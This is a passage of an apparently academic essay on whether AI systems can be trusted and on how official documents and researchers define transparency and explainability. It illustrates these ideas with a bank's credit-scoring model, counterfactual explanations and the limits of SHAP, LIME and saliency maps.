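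Here, as in Ferrario and colleagues' definition, a loan officer who has stopped questioning a model's scores trusts the model, whether or not the officer has good reason to. This unquestioning attitude saves time, which is a main reason to use a model, but it also makes the officer less likely to notice the model's errors.

### A separate concept for machines

Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI systems lack motives and obligations, but argue that a notion of trustworthy AI is still useful because people need a word for more than good performance. A system for detecting skin cancer can do very well in tests and still work badly on dark skin if its developers trained it mostly on images of light skin. High average accuracy isn't enough to make such a system trustworthy.

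They therefore propose a concept of trust in AI that is distinct from trust between people but shares a core with it. In both cases the trusted party must be reliable, but trust also gives people at risk some ethical assurance that reliability alone doesn't provide. If Jessie holds a rickety ladder while you climb it, you can feel safe partly because she is strong and partly because she is obliged not to drop you on purpose. For an AI system, they think fairness, transparency and human oversight can provide the ethical assurance. On this account, the category-mistake argument loses its force because it assumes that trust in machines has to follow the human model.

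The difficulty is that Jessie provides her own assurance by taking her obligation seriously, whereas a scoring model doesn't take fairness seriously. Somebody at the bank or its supplier has to keep testing the model for bias, and if they stop, there is no longer any assurance. Zanotti and colleagues also consider the objection that one could stretch the word "reliable" to cover ethics instead. Developers would then have to meet the same requirements under a less flattering name, which they would perhaps be less tempted to advertise.

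They don't want a special concept of trust for lifts and thermostats either. They think AI is different because people use it for high-stakes decisions and because it is often autonomous and opaque. But a ten-variable logistic regression for lending is neither very autonomous nor very opaque. This leads to the slightly awkward result that the officer might only be able to rely on the regression, but could trust a neural network that does the same job but is harder to understand.

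### Obligations that come with a job

Simion and Kelp (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. Choi explains in *The Trustworthiness of AI* that the system must have an obligation to do a task and a strong enough disposition to do it. The obligation can come from what designers made the system for, or from its etiological function, which is roughly what it has done in the past that explains why it still exists. For example, the etiological function of a heart is to pump blood, though nobody designed it.

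A model whose function is to estimate default risk is thus trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to estimate it well. Simion and Kelp say that their account explains why policies require properties such as safety, justice and explainability, which trustworthy AI systems often have. The idea is attractive because the usual lists of requirements seldom include reasons for these items.

But an obligation that comes from a function can only be as good as the function. Suppose a lender builds a model to find people who will struggle to repay and run up large fees. If the model finds them reliably, it does what its designers built it to do, so it seems to be trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account. They could reply that it is trustworthy only for that task, which is true but does not protect the borrowers.

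One repair is to derive a system's obligations from its role in a social practice. A model that does part of a loan officer's work would then be subject to the norms for loan officers, including the norm against discrimination, whatever its designers intended. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) offers another repair, which is to require that the technology be reliable and that the people and institutions involved with it be trustworthy. Either would rule out the predatory model. The second does so by also assessing the humans involved, which is close to what Ryan originally wanted.

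### Systems that judge people

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, think some AI systems can be trustworthy but most can't. The only candidates are systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for a benefit or harm. Loan scoring is one example. A chess program presumably isn't a candidate, however well it plays.

They model trust in AI on trust in institutions, to avoid either limiting trust to full moral agents or reducing it to reliability. They treat an AI system as a complex system spread across the organisation that uses it, rather than as a piece of software. To be trustworthy, the system must be competent at its task, respond to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provide evidence of both.

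Suppose an applicant missed three payments while in hospital and has paid on time ever since. The scoring model may have no way to take the hospital stay into account, but the bank still might if the officer can record it and ask for a second look. If the officer can only pass on the result, as Tomsett and colleagues suggest, the same software is part of a less trustworthy system.

This reply seems the most useful one for a bank supervisor because it identifies things a supervisor could look for. But it succeeds partly by counting the bank's procedures as part of the AI system. Ryan could agree with nearly all of it and still say that the applicant trusts the bank rather than the AI system.

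### The cost of giving up distrust

There are many definitions of trust, and it isn't obvious what could show that one of them is correct. Philosophers who practise conceptual engineering ask instead which concept of trust would be best to have. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain cooperation, make sense of feelings such as betrayal, and allow for distrust. Concepts that cover only agents can meet these criteria, and concepts that include machines can too, though less easily. Either kind would probably be adequate if everyone knew which one they were using.

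In practice, people confuse trust with reliance. Someone might call a chatbot trustworthy because it usually gets things right and then, without noticing, start to expect honesty and concern from it. Many critics of trustworthy AI fear this. Teaching people not to use the word for machines would remove the confusion, but so would teaching them to expect less when they use it.

Limiting the word "trust" in this way also has a drawback. If nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one either. An applicant who says she distrusts the bank's model would have to accept that she has made a category mistake. Her only other option would be to decline to rely on the model, but the bank is the one relying on it. Distrust brings suspicion and anger, which can put pressure on the people who make and use the technology.

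This is a good reason not to correct the applicant's wording, but a weaker reason to think that the model itself deserves distrust, since she could distrust the bank, which can do something about it. Her position is harder if she thinks the bank is honest but the model it bought from a supplier is bad, because she would then have to distrust a supplier whose name she will probably never learn.

### Trusting the people behind the system

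Another group of philosophers agrees that machines aren't proper objects of trust and concludes that we should trust the people around them instead. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, compares several versions of this idea. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge is really trusting its builders and maintainers. Bryson adds that institutions are already complex and autonomous, yet we hold them to account, often because they keep records of who did what and why. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong go further and would trust only the democratic and political culture around AI products.

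Philip Nickel takes a middle position, which Durán and Pozzi describe using a medical example. A doctor who lets an AI system answer certain questions gives it some of their own discretion and expects it to work as it should. The doctor expects this of the system, but its developers are the ones obliged to make it work, so the doctor trusts them through the system. A loan officer who lets a model decide routine cases could trust its developers in the same way. Durán and Pozzi object that this view leaves it unclear whether the doctor trusts the system or only its developers.

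Another of their objections to trusting the makers is that a system that learns may do things its makers couldn't foresee. This doesn't seem to rule out trusting the makers. A bank may not be able to predict which applicants its model will misjudge, but it can predict that there will be some and set up a way to find them.

Trusting the people behind an AI system, rather than the system itself, leaves much of the original problem unsolved. A bank has no feelings either, so on an affective account it is hardly easier to trust than its model. Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an organisation as such, or only the people in it. Unlike the model, though, a bank can make commitments, courts can hold it to them, and it can change its behaviour when customers complain.

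A worse difficulty is that many people are involved, and each may trust a person or an organisation, as these philosophers recommend, without anyone having checked the model. The officer may trust the bank's risk department, which trusts a supplier, which trusts whoever assembled the data.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) criticise official frameworks, including the EU's, for treating trust as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. They describe trust instead as a moral relationship between people, with the AI system in the middle. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with others make someone a person, and recommend long collaboration with the communities that a system will affect. A bank that followed this advice would talk to rural borrowers before building a model to score them. They also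 think that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may be right to distrust AI systems, even ones that comply with every principle. They illustrate their principles with cases from healthcare and education, which do not show that the approach would work in lending.

Durán and Pozzi leave trust at the level of groups and institutions to future research. They think researchers should first properly examine whether AI systems are reliable, since every defence of trust in AI assumes that AI systems can be reliable.

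### Systems that talk and act

Ryan and Al both limit their arguments to narrow AI. In 2020, Ryan could set aside general AI, which can solve unfamiliar tasks without human help, as speculative. Today's general-purpose models come much closer to that description, so these arguments now leave out some of the systems people are most likely to say they trust.

Much of Ryan's argument also applies to chatbots that can do many tasks, since that ability doesn't by itself give a system feelings or make it a sensible target for blame. Al's argument applies less easily. A scoring model gives the same score whether or not anyone is counting on it, but a chatbot may well answer differently if a customer says that a house purchase depends on the answer. It might recheck a figure or add a warning. Al could reply that the chatbot is responding to the customer's words, not their trust. That may be true,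 but the argument would then depend on what goes on inside the machine, and it had seemed not to.

Few philosophers seem to have argued outright that conversation changes the premises. Chen comes close by counting language processing among the intelligent behaviour that gives AI its derived intentionality. According to Freiman, Margit Sutrop allows for direct trust in human-like AI, but not in systems designed for specific tasks.

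Wood argues from what systems do rather than what they say. Systems that adapt to their surroundings with incomplete information will always be somewhat unpredictable. In medicine and war, where mistakes can quickly kill people, Wood suggests we start by treating such systems like working dogs, and the people in charge of them as handlers rather than users. A handler has to know the animal's habits and limits, and is responsible for what it does. Wood hopes people will eventually see these systems as collaborators.

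Comparing an autonomous weapon to a dog changes what we should expect of the human handler, but it doesn't show that the machine has motives or can take responsibility. Al accepts that animals may respond to trust, and a dog can want to please its handler, which an autonomous weapon doesn't, as far as anyone knows. Wood admits that the analogy is imperfect but defends it as a practical starting point.

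### Who answers for a wrong score

Suppose a supplier trained a credit-scoring model on records that wrongly listed some repaid loans as defaults, and a bank refuses a creditworthy applicant as a result. Almost everyone in this debate would say that blaming the model doesn't excuse the people involved, but they would hold different people responsible.

Ryan would hold both the supplier and the bank responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that it can be unfair to blame people for what a learning system does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that a car maker couldn't escape responsibility for a crash by saying that the car made its own decision, and that it would be good if responsibility made companies more cautious. On Nickel's view, the supplier was obliged to make sure that the model worked, though the bank still made a morally weighty choice when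 it gave the model discretion. Purves and colleagues' account focuses on the bank and whether its procedures could have caught the mistake.

Applied to lending, Wood's approach would make the loan officer the handler. That would be reasonable if the officer knows the model's weaknesses and can overrule it, but unfair if the officer sees only a red, amber or green rating and has to follow it. A bank could also use the idea to shift blame onto its most junior staff.

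Durán and Pozzi point out that AI systems also affect trust between people, for example in lending. When a model classifies a loan applicant as a bad risk, people may distrust the applicant's ability to repay. Whether or not anyone trusts the model, the bank has decided not to trust the applicant, and someone at the bank needs the authority to reconsider that decision.

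## How do official documents separate transparency from explainability?

Most official documents on AI support transparency and explainability. They broadly agree that transparency means telling people about an AI system and that explainability means helping them understand what it produced. Both can help an applicant who wants a bank to reconsider a refusal and first has to find out something about how the bank reached it. The documents otherwise differ a lot, even on whether explainability is part of transparency.

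### The current wording

Two of the main documents come from intergovernmental bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The relevant principle is *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

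The rest are technical standards. ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) sets out a basic vocabulary for the field, and two later documents are more specialised. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification, deals with explainability. ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), lists the kinds of information that an organisation might disclose. The engineering association IEEE has its own standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001.

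The table compares their wording. It takes the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of explainability from *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022), in which ITI, a technology trade association, adopts that definition.

| Document | Edition | Transparency | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principle 1.3 | Revised 2024 | "disclosing when AI is being used", and helping people understand how a system is developed and works | Helping affected people "to understand how it was arrived at" |
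| UNESCO Recommendation | 2021 | "providing appropriate information to the respective addressees" | "making intelligible and providing insight into the outcome of AI systems" |
| NIST framework 1.0 | 2023 | How far "information about an AI system and its outputs is available" | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | Information for stakeholders on matters such as features, limitations and design choices | Ability to "express important factors influencing the AI system results" understandably |
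| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | September 2025 | A label that some people use for explainability | "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | November 2025 | "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system" | Uses the vocabulary of 22989 |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Graded levels of information for each group of stakeholders | Explanations on request count towards the higher levels for users |

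None of these definitions seems to have changed in 2026, although two of the bodies have revisions under way. NIST is updating all of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice now at the top of that document, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction doesn't cover transparency or explainability. Voting on a draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 closed in November 2025. The amendment adds terms for generative AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), so it will probably matter little for loan scoring.

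The OECD's 2024 revision changed what people should be told about AI systems. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) quotes the earlier wording, under which people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The current text calls for plain information about factors and logic only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an outcome should still get information that enables them to do so, but it no longer has to be plain or cover any particular subject. The revision also added other information to be provided, including the sources of a system's data and its capabilities and limitations.

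The OECD also replaced "outcome" with "output". In lending, the output is a score and the outcome is a refusal, so a bank could read the new text to mean that it must explain only the score. The OECD may not have intended to change the meaning, since its commentary on the principle still refers to outcomes and easy-to-understand information.

### What happened, how and why

NIST distinguishes the terms by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

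Suppose the bank uses a simple logistic regression. It starts from −3 and adds 0.8 for each unit of debt and 0.5 for each missed payment. An applicant with two units of debt and one missed payment gets −3 + 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.9, which converts to a 29% chance of default. The bank refuses anyone above 20%. An auditor could see what happened from a log of the application, the score and the refusal, and a risk analyst could see from the sum how the model reached 29%. For NIST's "why", the applicant might learn that debt raised the score the most, and that about 29 in 100 similar borrowers default if the model is accurate.

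"Debt raised the score the most" summarizes the sum, so it answers "how" as well as "why". The applicant might also mean something else by "why". If they ask why a unit of debt adds 0.8, the answer is that this number fitted the records of past borrowers. If they ask why the bank refuses people at 20% and not at 30%, the answer is that managers chose that cutoff, which is not part of the model. NIST would put the managers' decision under transparency, which it says covers design decisions, training data, the structure of the model, and who made the decisions about deployment. That is much more than "what happened", and the structure of the model seems to belong under "how".

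NIST is also a bit inconsistent about whether explainability concerns a system or a single decision. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which sounds like a general account that would be the same for every applicant. But the "how" question is about how the system made a particular decision. In an earlier draft, NIST (2021) divided the terms differently. Transparency meant that a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability meant that people can easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability meant that they can use its output to make a meaningful decision.

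Other bodies differ on whether explainability answers "how" or "why". The OECD ties it to how a system arrived at an outcome, while TS 6254 ties it to the reasons for a system's behaviour. ITI presents the definition from 22989 as an answer to "why", but then suggests that explainability focuses more on the "how" and interpretability more on the cause of a decision.

The three questions are still a decent checklist for a bank to go through for each group of people involved with or affected by the model. But they are a poor guide to which word in a policy covers a particular duty, because most of what an applicant wants to know could fall under at least two of the questions.

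### The organisation, the system and the output

A bank can disclose information about itself, its scoring system or one applicant's score. The taxonomy in 12792 has the widest range, with separate chapters for a system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. The context chapter includes labour practices and environmental effects, and the system chapter includes governance and risk management. A bank could therefore use the taxonomy to report its model's computing costs, the origin of its training data and the committee that approved the model, without mentioning any applicant.

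TS 6254 covers only methods for explaining how models and systems behave. The OECD wants people to know that they are dealing with AI and how developers trained it, and it also wants affected people to understand particular results. An explanation of a result might give the main factors, the determinant factors, or the reason why similar-looking cases came out differently, such as when only one of two applicants on the same salary gets a loan. The OECD generally does not call for disclosing source code or proprietary datasets, partly because they may be trade secrets and partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

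The documents also differ about who should get the information. NIST's definition of transparency refers to "individuals interacting" with a system, whether or not they know they are doing so. It isn't clear that this includes a loan applicant if a loan officer types in the details and reads the result, because the officer is then the one interacting with the model. Past borrowers whose records were used to train the model almost certainly don't count. The OECD's explainability is for people affected by an outcome, which includes the applicant but probably not the past borrowers.

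ISO/IEC uses the broadest term, "stakeholder", which means anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected" by it. That includes the applicant, the past borrowers, the supervisor and perhaps a local newspaper, but a duty to inform stakeholders in general doesn't specify whom the bank should inform first.

In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including 22989 and the EU's AI Act, against 24 criteria and found similar gaps. No two of the documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All seven tie transparency to the needs of particular audiences, but only four explicitly name testing or auditing organisations as an audience, and only two clearly name regulators. Standard 22989 uses the broad word "stakeholder" but is the only one that doesn't single out affected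 people who don't use the system. At least two researchers read each document, and at least five had to take part in settling a disagreement. This was a pilot study, and the researchers marked many entries as unclear, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern.

### Available or understood

According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, an organisation can be transparent by providing raw information, but explainability seems to require information that people can understand. A bank would then be transparent if it gave an applicant a spreadsheet of weights, and it would be offering an explanation if it told the applicant in plain language that debt was the main problem.

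This is probably the most useful distinction between the terms, but the official texts don't apply it consistently. The OECD's account of transparency includes enabling people to understand how a system works. UNESCO says the aim of giving people information is to enable their understanding. NIST's basic definition requires only that information is available, but it adds that "meaningful transparency" gives people information suited to their role and knowledge. By that standard, the spreadsheet would be enough for an auditor but not for most applicants. So a bank can't assume that publishing information is enough just because a policy says "transparent" rather than "explainable".

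The distinction affects how anyone could check whether the bank has complied. A supervisor can check availability by going down a list to see what is missing. The contents of 12792 could serve as such a list, although ISO/IEC presents it as a way to identify information needs rather than as a set of pass marks. NIST is working on more practical guidance. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that the agency published draft templates for documenting datasets and models, with comments open until 16 September 2026. In its outline of the project, NIST says the guidance will list fields that such documents should or could include. A supervisor could easily spot an empty field, but a misleading one might be harder to detect.

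TS 6254 defines explainability in terms of "a given human audience", so a bank checking whether its credit-scoring system is explainable would have to choose an audience and test whether its members understand the reasons for a score. For example, it could give loan officers the explanations for some past applications and ask them which change would have turned a refusal into an approval. Loan officers might understand the explanations when applicants do not, so a claim that the system is "explainable" would be incomplete unless it named the audience.

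IEEE 7001 comes closest to making transparency testable. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels involve documentation and training material. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can test whether the system has these functions, but that doesn't show whether its answers are any good.

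The OECD's principle is the easiest to meet. It requires information that is "meaningful", "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art", and a bank could dispute what each of these terms means. Such wording is reasonable for a principle that governments with very different legal systems have to accept, but it is less reasonable for a bank to cite the principle as evidence that its own model is transparent.

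### Which term contains the other

Many documents treat explainability as one part of transparency. Genovesi and colleagues found that six of the seven documents they examined relate transparency to explaining particular outputs. The exception was IEEE 7000, a standard on ethics in system design that isn't specific to AI and is separate from IEEE 7001. ITI also puts explainability under transparency, alongside interpretability and disclosure. It uses "disclosure" mainly to mean telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

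NIST calls transparency, explainability and interpretability distinct characteristics that support each other. It pairs transparency with accountability, and explainability with interpretability. UNESCO lists transparency and explainability together and describes them as closely related. The OECD names both in the title of its principle and explains them one after the other in its commentary, but the text of the principle places explainability under transparency. Organisations commit only to "transparency and responsible disclosure", and the duty to help people understand an output is an item under that commitment.

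TS 6254 makes explainability the larger term. ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, where people discuss the same methods as explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term so that the document can help organisations meet legal requirements "labelled one way or another". This is sensible for a guide to methods, but the same ISO/IEC subcommittee published its transparency taxonomy two months later, partly to establish consistent terminology. The contents page of TS 6254 also lists "transparency requirements" among the technical constraints on explanation methods, presumably because some methods need access to a model's internals. In that sense, transparency would be something you need before you can explain, rather than a larger category that includes explaining.

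The difference could matter if a supplier signs a contract promising a bank a "transparent" scoring model. On ITI's usage, the bank might expect reasons for individual scores. On NIST's usage, the supplier could provide documentation of the model and its training data and say that reasons for scores were a separate matter. Each could cite a respectable document in support. Writing "reasons for individual scores" into the contract would avoid the dispute and take less effort than agreeing on a definition.

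### Transparency as a property of the model

Researchers who build and study models often use "transparency" more narrowly than policy documents do. Larsson and Heintz note that research on explainable AI focuses on the model, while policy documents such as the EU expert group's guidelines use a broader concept of transparency. According to *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), transparency is the same as interpretability if we consider only a system's algorithmic properties. In that paper, a system is interpretable if a reasonably skilled person can understand an output, and how the system produced it from the input, without any explanation from the system.

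The computer scientist Zachary Lipton set out an influential version of this idea in 2018. He divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and explanations that people produce after the model has given its output. Transparency then has three forms:

- **Simulatability** means that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time. Kieser and colleagues describe this as being able to "think along" with the system. Anyone with a calculator can do this for the regression above.
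- **Decomposability** means that each part of the model makes sense by itself, including its inputs and weights. The regression would lose this if the bank replaced "missed payments" with a supplier's secret index of financial behaviour, even though the sum would be just as short.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a logistic regression, mathematicians can show under fairly ordinary conditions that training will find the one set of weights that fits best. They generally can't show this for deep neural networks.

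A model's size affects whether a person can simulate it by working through its calculations. A regression with 5,000 variables has the same form as one with ten, but nobody could work through it in a reasonable time. A small neural network might be easier to simulate, so the type of model doesn't determine whether it is transparent.

In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel divided transparency differently, for complex computer systems in general. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a system as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what the program did on a particular occasion, with the data and machine actually used.

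A bank can have one of these kinds of transparency without the others. The risk team may know the whole formula (functional) without having seen the supplier's code (structural). If a bug makes the code treat a monthly income as a yearly one, the team can't detect it from the formula. If the code is correct but somebody loaded last year's data on the day of the application, only a record of that run will show what went wrong. Run transparency is close to what NIST means by "what happened", and it may be the kind that a wrongly refused applicant needs most. Lipton's scheme has no obvious place for it, because his three forms describe a model and its training rather than a particular use of the model.

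### Applying the definitions to the bank

The mortgage model behind the Dutch bank's traffic-light display is very transparent by Lipton's criteria. An analyst can work through it by hand, the variables presumably mean something to people in lending, and the training procedure is well understood. The bank kept the details to itself, but this doesn't change the assessment, because the criteria concern what a person could understand if they had the model in front of them.

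The same system does badly by the definition in 12792, which requires that stakeholders receive relevant information. The bank's employees received only a colour. That may be all the information relevant to an officer who only passes on the result, and the bank could also point to the standard's section on constraints on disclosure. But the colour doesn't help an applicant decide whether to pay off a debt or look for a steadier job.

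If the bank switched to a large neural network and published thorough documentation of its purpose, data and error rates, the results could easily reverse, with the new system doing better under 12792 and failing Lipton's first test. A bank that wanted to call itself transparent could therefore pick whichever definition suited the model it already had.

Definitions of explainability also differ on whether the regression qualifies. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* calls a system explainable only if its output comes with an automatically generated explanation. A regression that returns only a score doesn't qualify, however easy it is to follow, but it would if the bank added a tool that reported the weights behind each score. Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, the regression could already count as explainable to the bank's analysts without that tool, because the definition includes methods that let people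 interpret a system for themselves.

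## Can a system be transparent without being explainable, or explainable without being transparent?

A system can be transparent without being explainable, and explainable without being transparent. A bank can tell a rejected applicant what would have led to approval while keeping its formula secret. If a developer publishes every number in a model, there may still be no one who can say why it gave a particular answer. The table has one case for each combination.

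| | People can get an understandable account of an output | People can't get one |
|---|---|---|
| Workings disclosed | A three-rule model that predicts arrests | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a language model with public weights, training data and code |
| Workings secret | A bank's private formula, plus a letter saying what would have led to approval | BreezoMeter's air-quality model in 2018 |

The arrest model and the air-quality model both come from Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The arrest model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from Florida records, and its code and data are public. Anyone can see why the model flagged someone, and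 so can object that being a 19-year-old man shouldn't count against a defendant.

BreezoMeter supplied Google with air-quality predictions during the 2018 California wildfires. Its proprietary model rated the air as good while several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The public had no access to the model and no account of what went wrong.

### Explaining a refusal without revealing the formula

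Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who gets 0 or more:

score = −2 + 0.05 × income in thousands − missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

An applicant with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and four years in her job scores −2 + 2 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so the bank refuses her. Without the missed payment she would have scored 0.4, and with an income of 52,000 she would have scored 0. The bank can tell her both facts without disclosing the numbers in the formula.

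Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals. Such an explanation says that a score resulted from certain variables having certain values, and that other values would have produced a different score with everything else unchanged. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of this requires knowing a model's internal logic. For example, an applicant who is told that a missed payment affected her score can challenge the record if she never missed one. If she did, she can't undo it, and it is more useful for her to know what income would have changed the result. For this reason they suggest offering several counterfactuals.

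The same approach works for a neural network. To find a counterfactual, the bank keeps the model's weights fixed and has the training algorithm adjust the applicant's details instead, looking for details x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real details and f is the model. The squared term penalises details that miss the target score, and the distance term penalises details that are far from the real ones. The bank raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two things.

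The bank's choice of distance measure affects which explanation the applicant gets. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and missed payments by one, the extra 12,000 of income counts as 12/10 = 1.2 and the missed payment as 1, so the missed payment is the closest counterfactual. If incomes typically vary by 15,000, the extra income counts as only 0.8 and is the closest instead. Rudin objects that people want to know which change is easiest for them, which a bank can't work out without asking, and the applicant herself may be wrong about how hard it is to get a raise.

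Counterfactuals can also hide discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They computed what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the two black students, the changes included being white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. For the three white students, only the exam scores changed. A counterfactual that leaves out race is therefore no evidence that race didn't matter, and a bank could send thousands of accurate letters without revealing a bias. Wachter and colleagues think statistics on large numbers of decisions are a better way to find bias.

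If the formula is this simple, it may not stay secret for long. If the bank also tells the applicant that ten years in her job would have been enough, she can infer that six more years are worth as much as 12,000 in income, or 2,000 a year. If a friend with the same income and job history but two missed payments hears that he needs 72,000, each missed payment must raise the required income by 20,000. Assuming that the bank adds up the factors, the two of them can now work out the whole approval rule, which requires an income of at least 40,000, plus 20,000 for each missed payment, minus 2,000 for each year in the job. Rudin points out that this risk gives companies a reason to make their secret models complicated.

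### What published weights do and don't provide

Publishing a language model's weights lets anyone run the model, retrain it and record what happens inside it. Many developers release only the weights. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the research institute AI2 also releases the training data and code for its OLMo models, so outsiders can look for problems in the data too.

Disclosing a model's weights doesn't explain why it produced a particular output. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think has about 32 billion weights, and reading one per second would take roughly a thousand years. Even reading them all wouldn't be enough, because individual parameters don't represent anything in the way that parts of a scientific model do, as *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) points out. Small networks can be hard to explain too. The law-school network had only 941 weights, and Wachter and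 colleagues still considered its internal state hard to convey.

In a sense the full calculation is a perfect explanation, because it includes everything that produced the output. But it doesn't show which of its billions of steps mattered. Any summary short enough to understand has to leave things out, which makes it less faithful. Schuster and Boge think the right balance between faithfulness and brevity depends on the purpose, since someone debugging a model needs more detail than someone deciding whether to accept one prediction.

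Outsiders can still find out why a model did something by experimenting on it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that looks for odd behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

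This is a decent explanation, and anyone who can send prompts to a model can run such an experiment, even if the weights are secret. If a bank used a language model to assess loan applications, it could change one line of a refused application and run it again. The bank might learn more about the refusal this way than outsiders who had the model's weights but not the bank's instructions to it.

### When explanations disagree or mislead

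Many explanation methods work after the fact, by probing a model that people can't understand directly. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the original for cases close to the one being explained. SHAP divides credit for a prediction among the inputs. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a network responded to. Schuster and Boge cite research in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

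Explanation methods can give different results even when they all work correctly. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has high debt or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. One method might remove each problem in turn and check whether the decision changes. It doesn't, because the other problem remains, so both get a score of zero. The idea behind SHAP is to start from an applicant with neither problem, add the problems in every possible order and average the effects. Whichever problem comes first causes the refusal, so each gets a score of one half. The bank could therefore tell the applicant that her debt made no difference or that it was half the reason, depending on the method it used.

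Other explanations are poor. Rudin shows saliency maps for a photo of a husky in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photo the network used, but not how it used them. Schuster and Boge mention a study in which most types of saliency map were strikingly similar whether they came from trained networks or from untrained networks with random weights.

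An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores of a tool that never uses it directly. Leaving race out would not make the tool's scores fair. Similarly, a bank's explanation tool could attribute a decision to an applicant's postcode when the model had used only income, and the applicant might move house without changing the result.

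Usually nobody has the correct explanation to compare these accounts with. Schuster and Boge therefore propose two tests of consistency. The test of a single method, which they call explanation method robustness, is whether it gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. If z is an input together with its output, and X(z) is the explanation, the requirement for similar cases is

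if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

where d′ and d measure how far apart two cases or two explanations are, and the tolerances ε and δ depend on the context. A method that blamed debt for one refusal and a short job history for a nearly identical one would fail. The saliency maps that looked alike for trained and untrained networks fail the requirement to treat different models differently.

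Methods that pass can then be tested for explanatory robustness, which requires that several methods with the same goal agree about the same case and stop agreeing when the cases are different. The second condition guards against methods that would agree about anything.

These are sensible minimum standards, but Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong. They ran no experiments to test how often explanations that meet the standards are right. How the standards apply also depends heavily on what counts as "the same goal". In the example of debt and missed payments, both methods seem to explain the same refusal, but they disagree because they use different definitions of "contribution".

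Some philosophers reply that extensive testing can partly make up for not understanding a model. Schuster and Boge doubt that we know how much testing is enough.

### Rudin's case for understandable models

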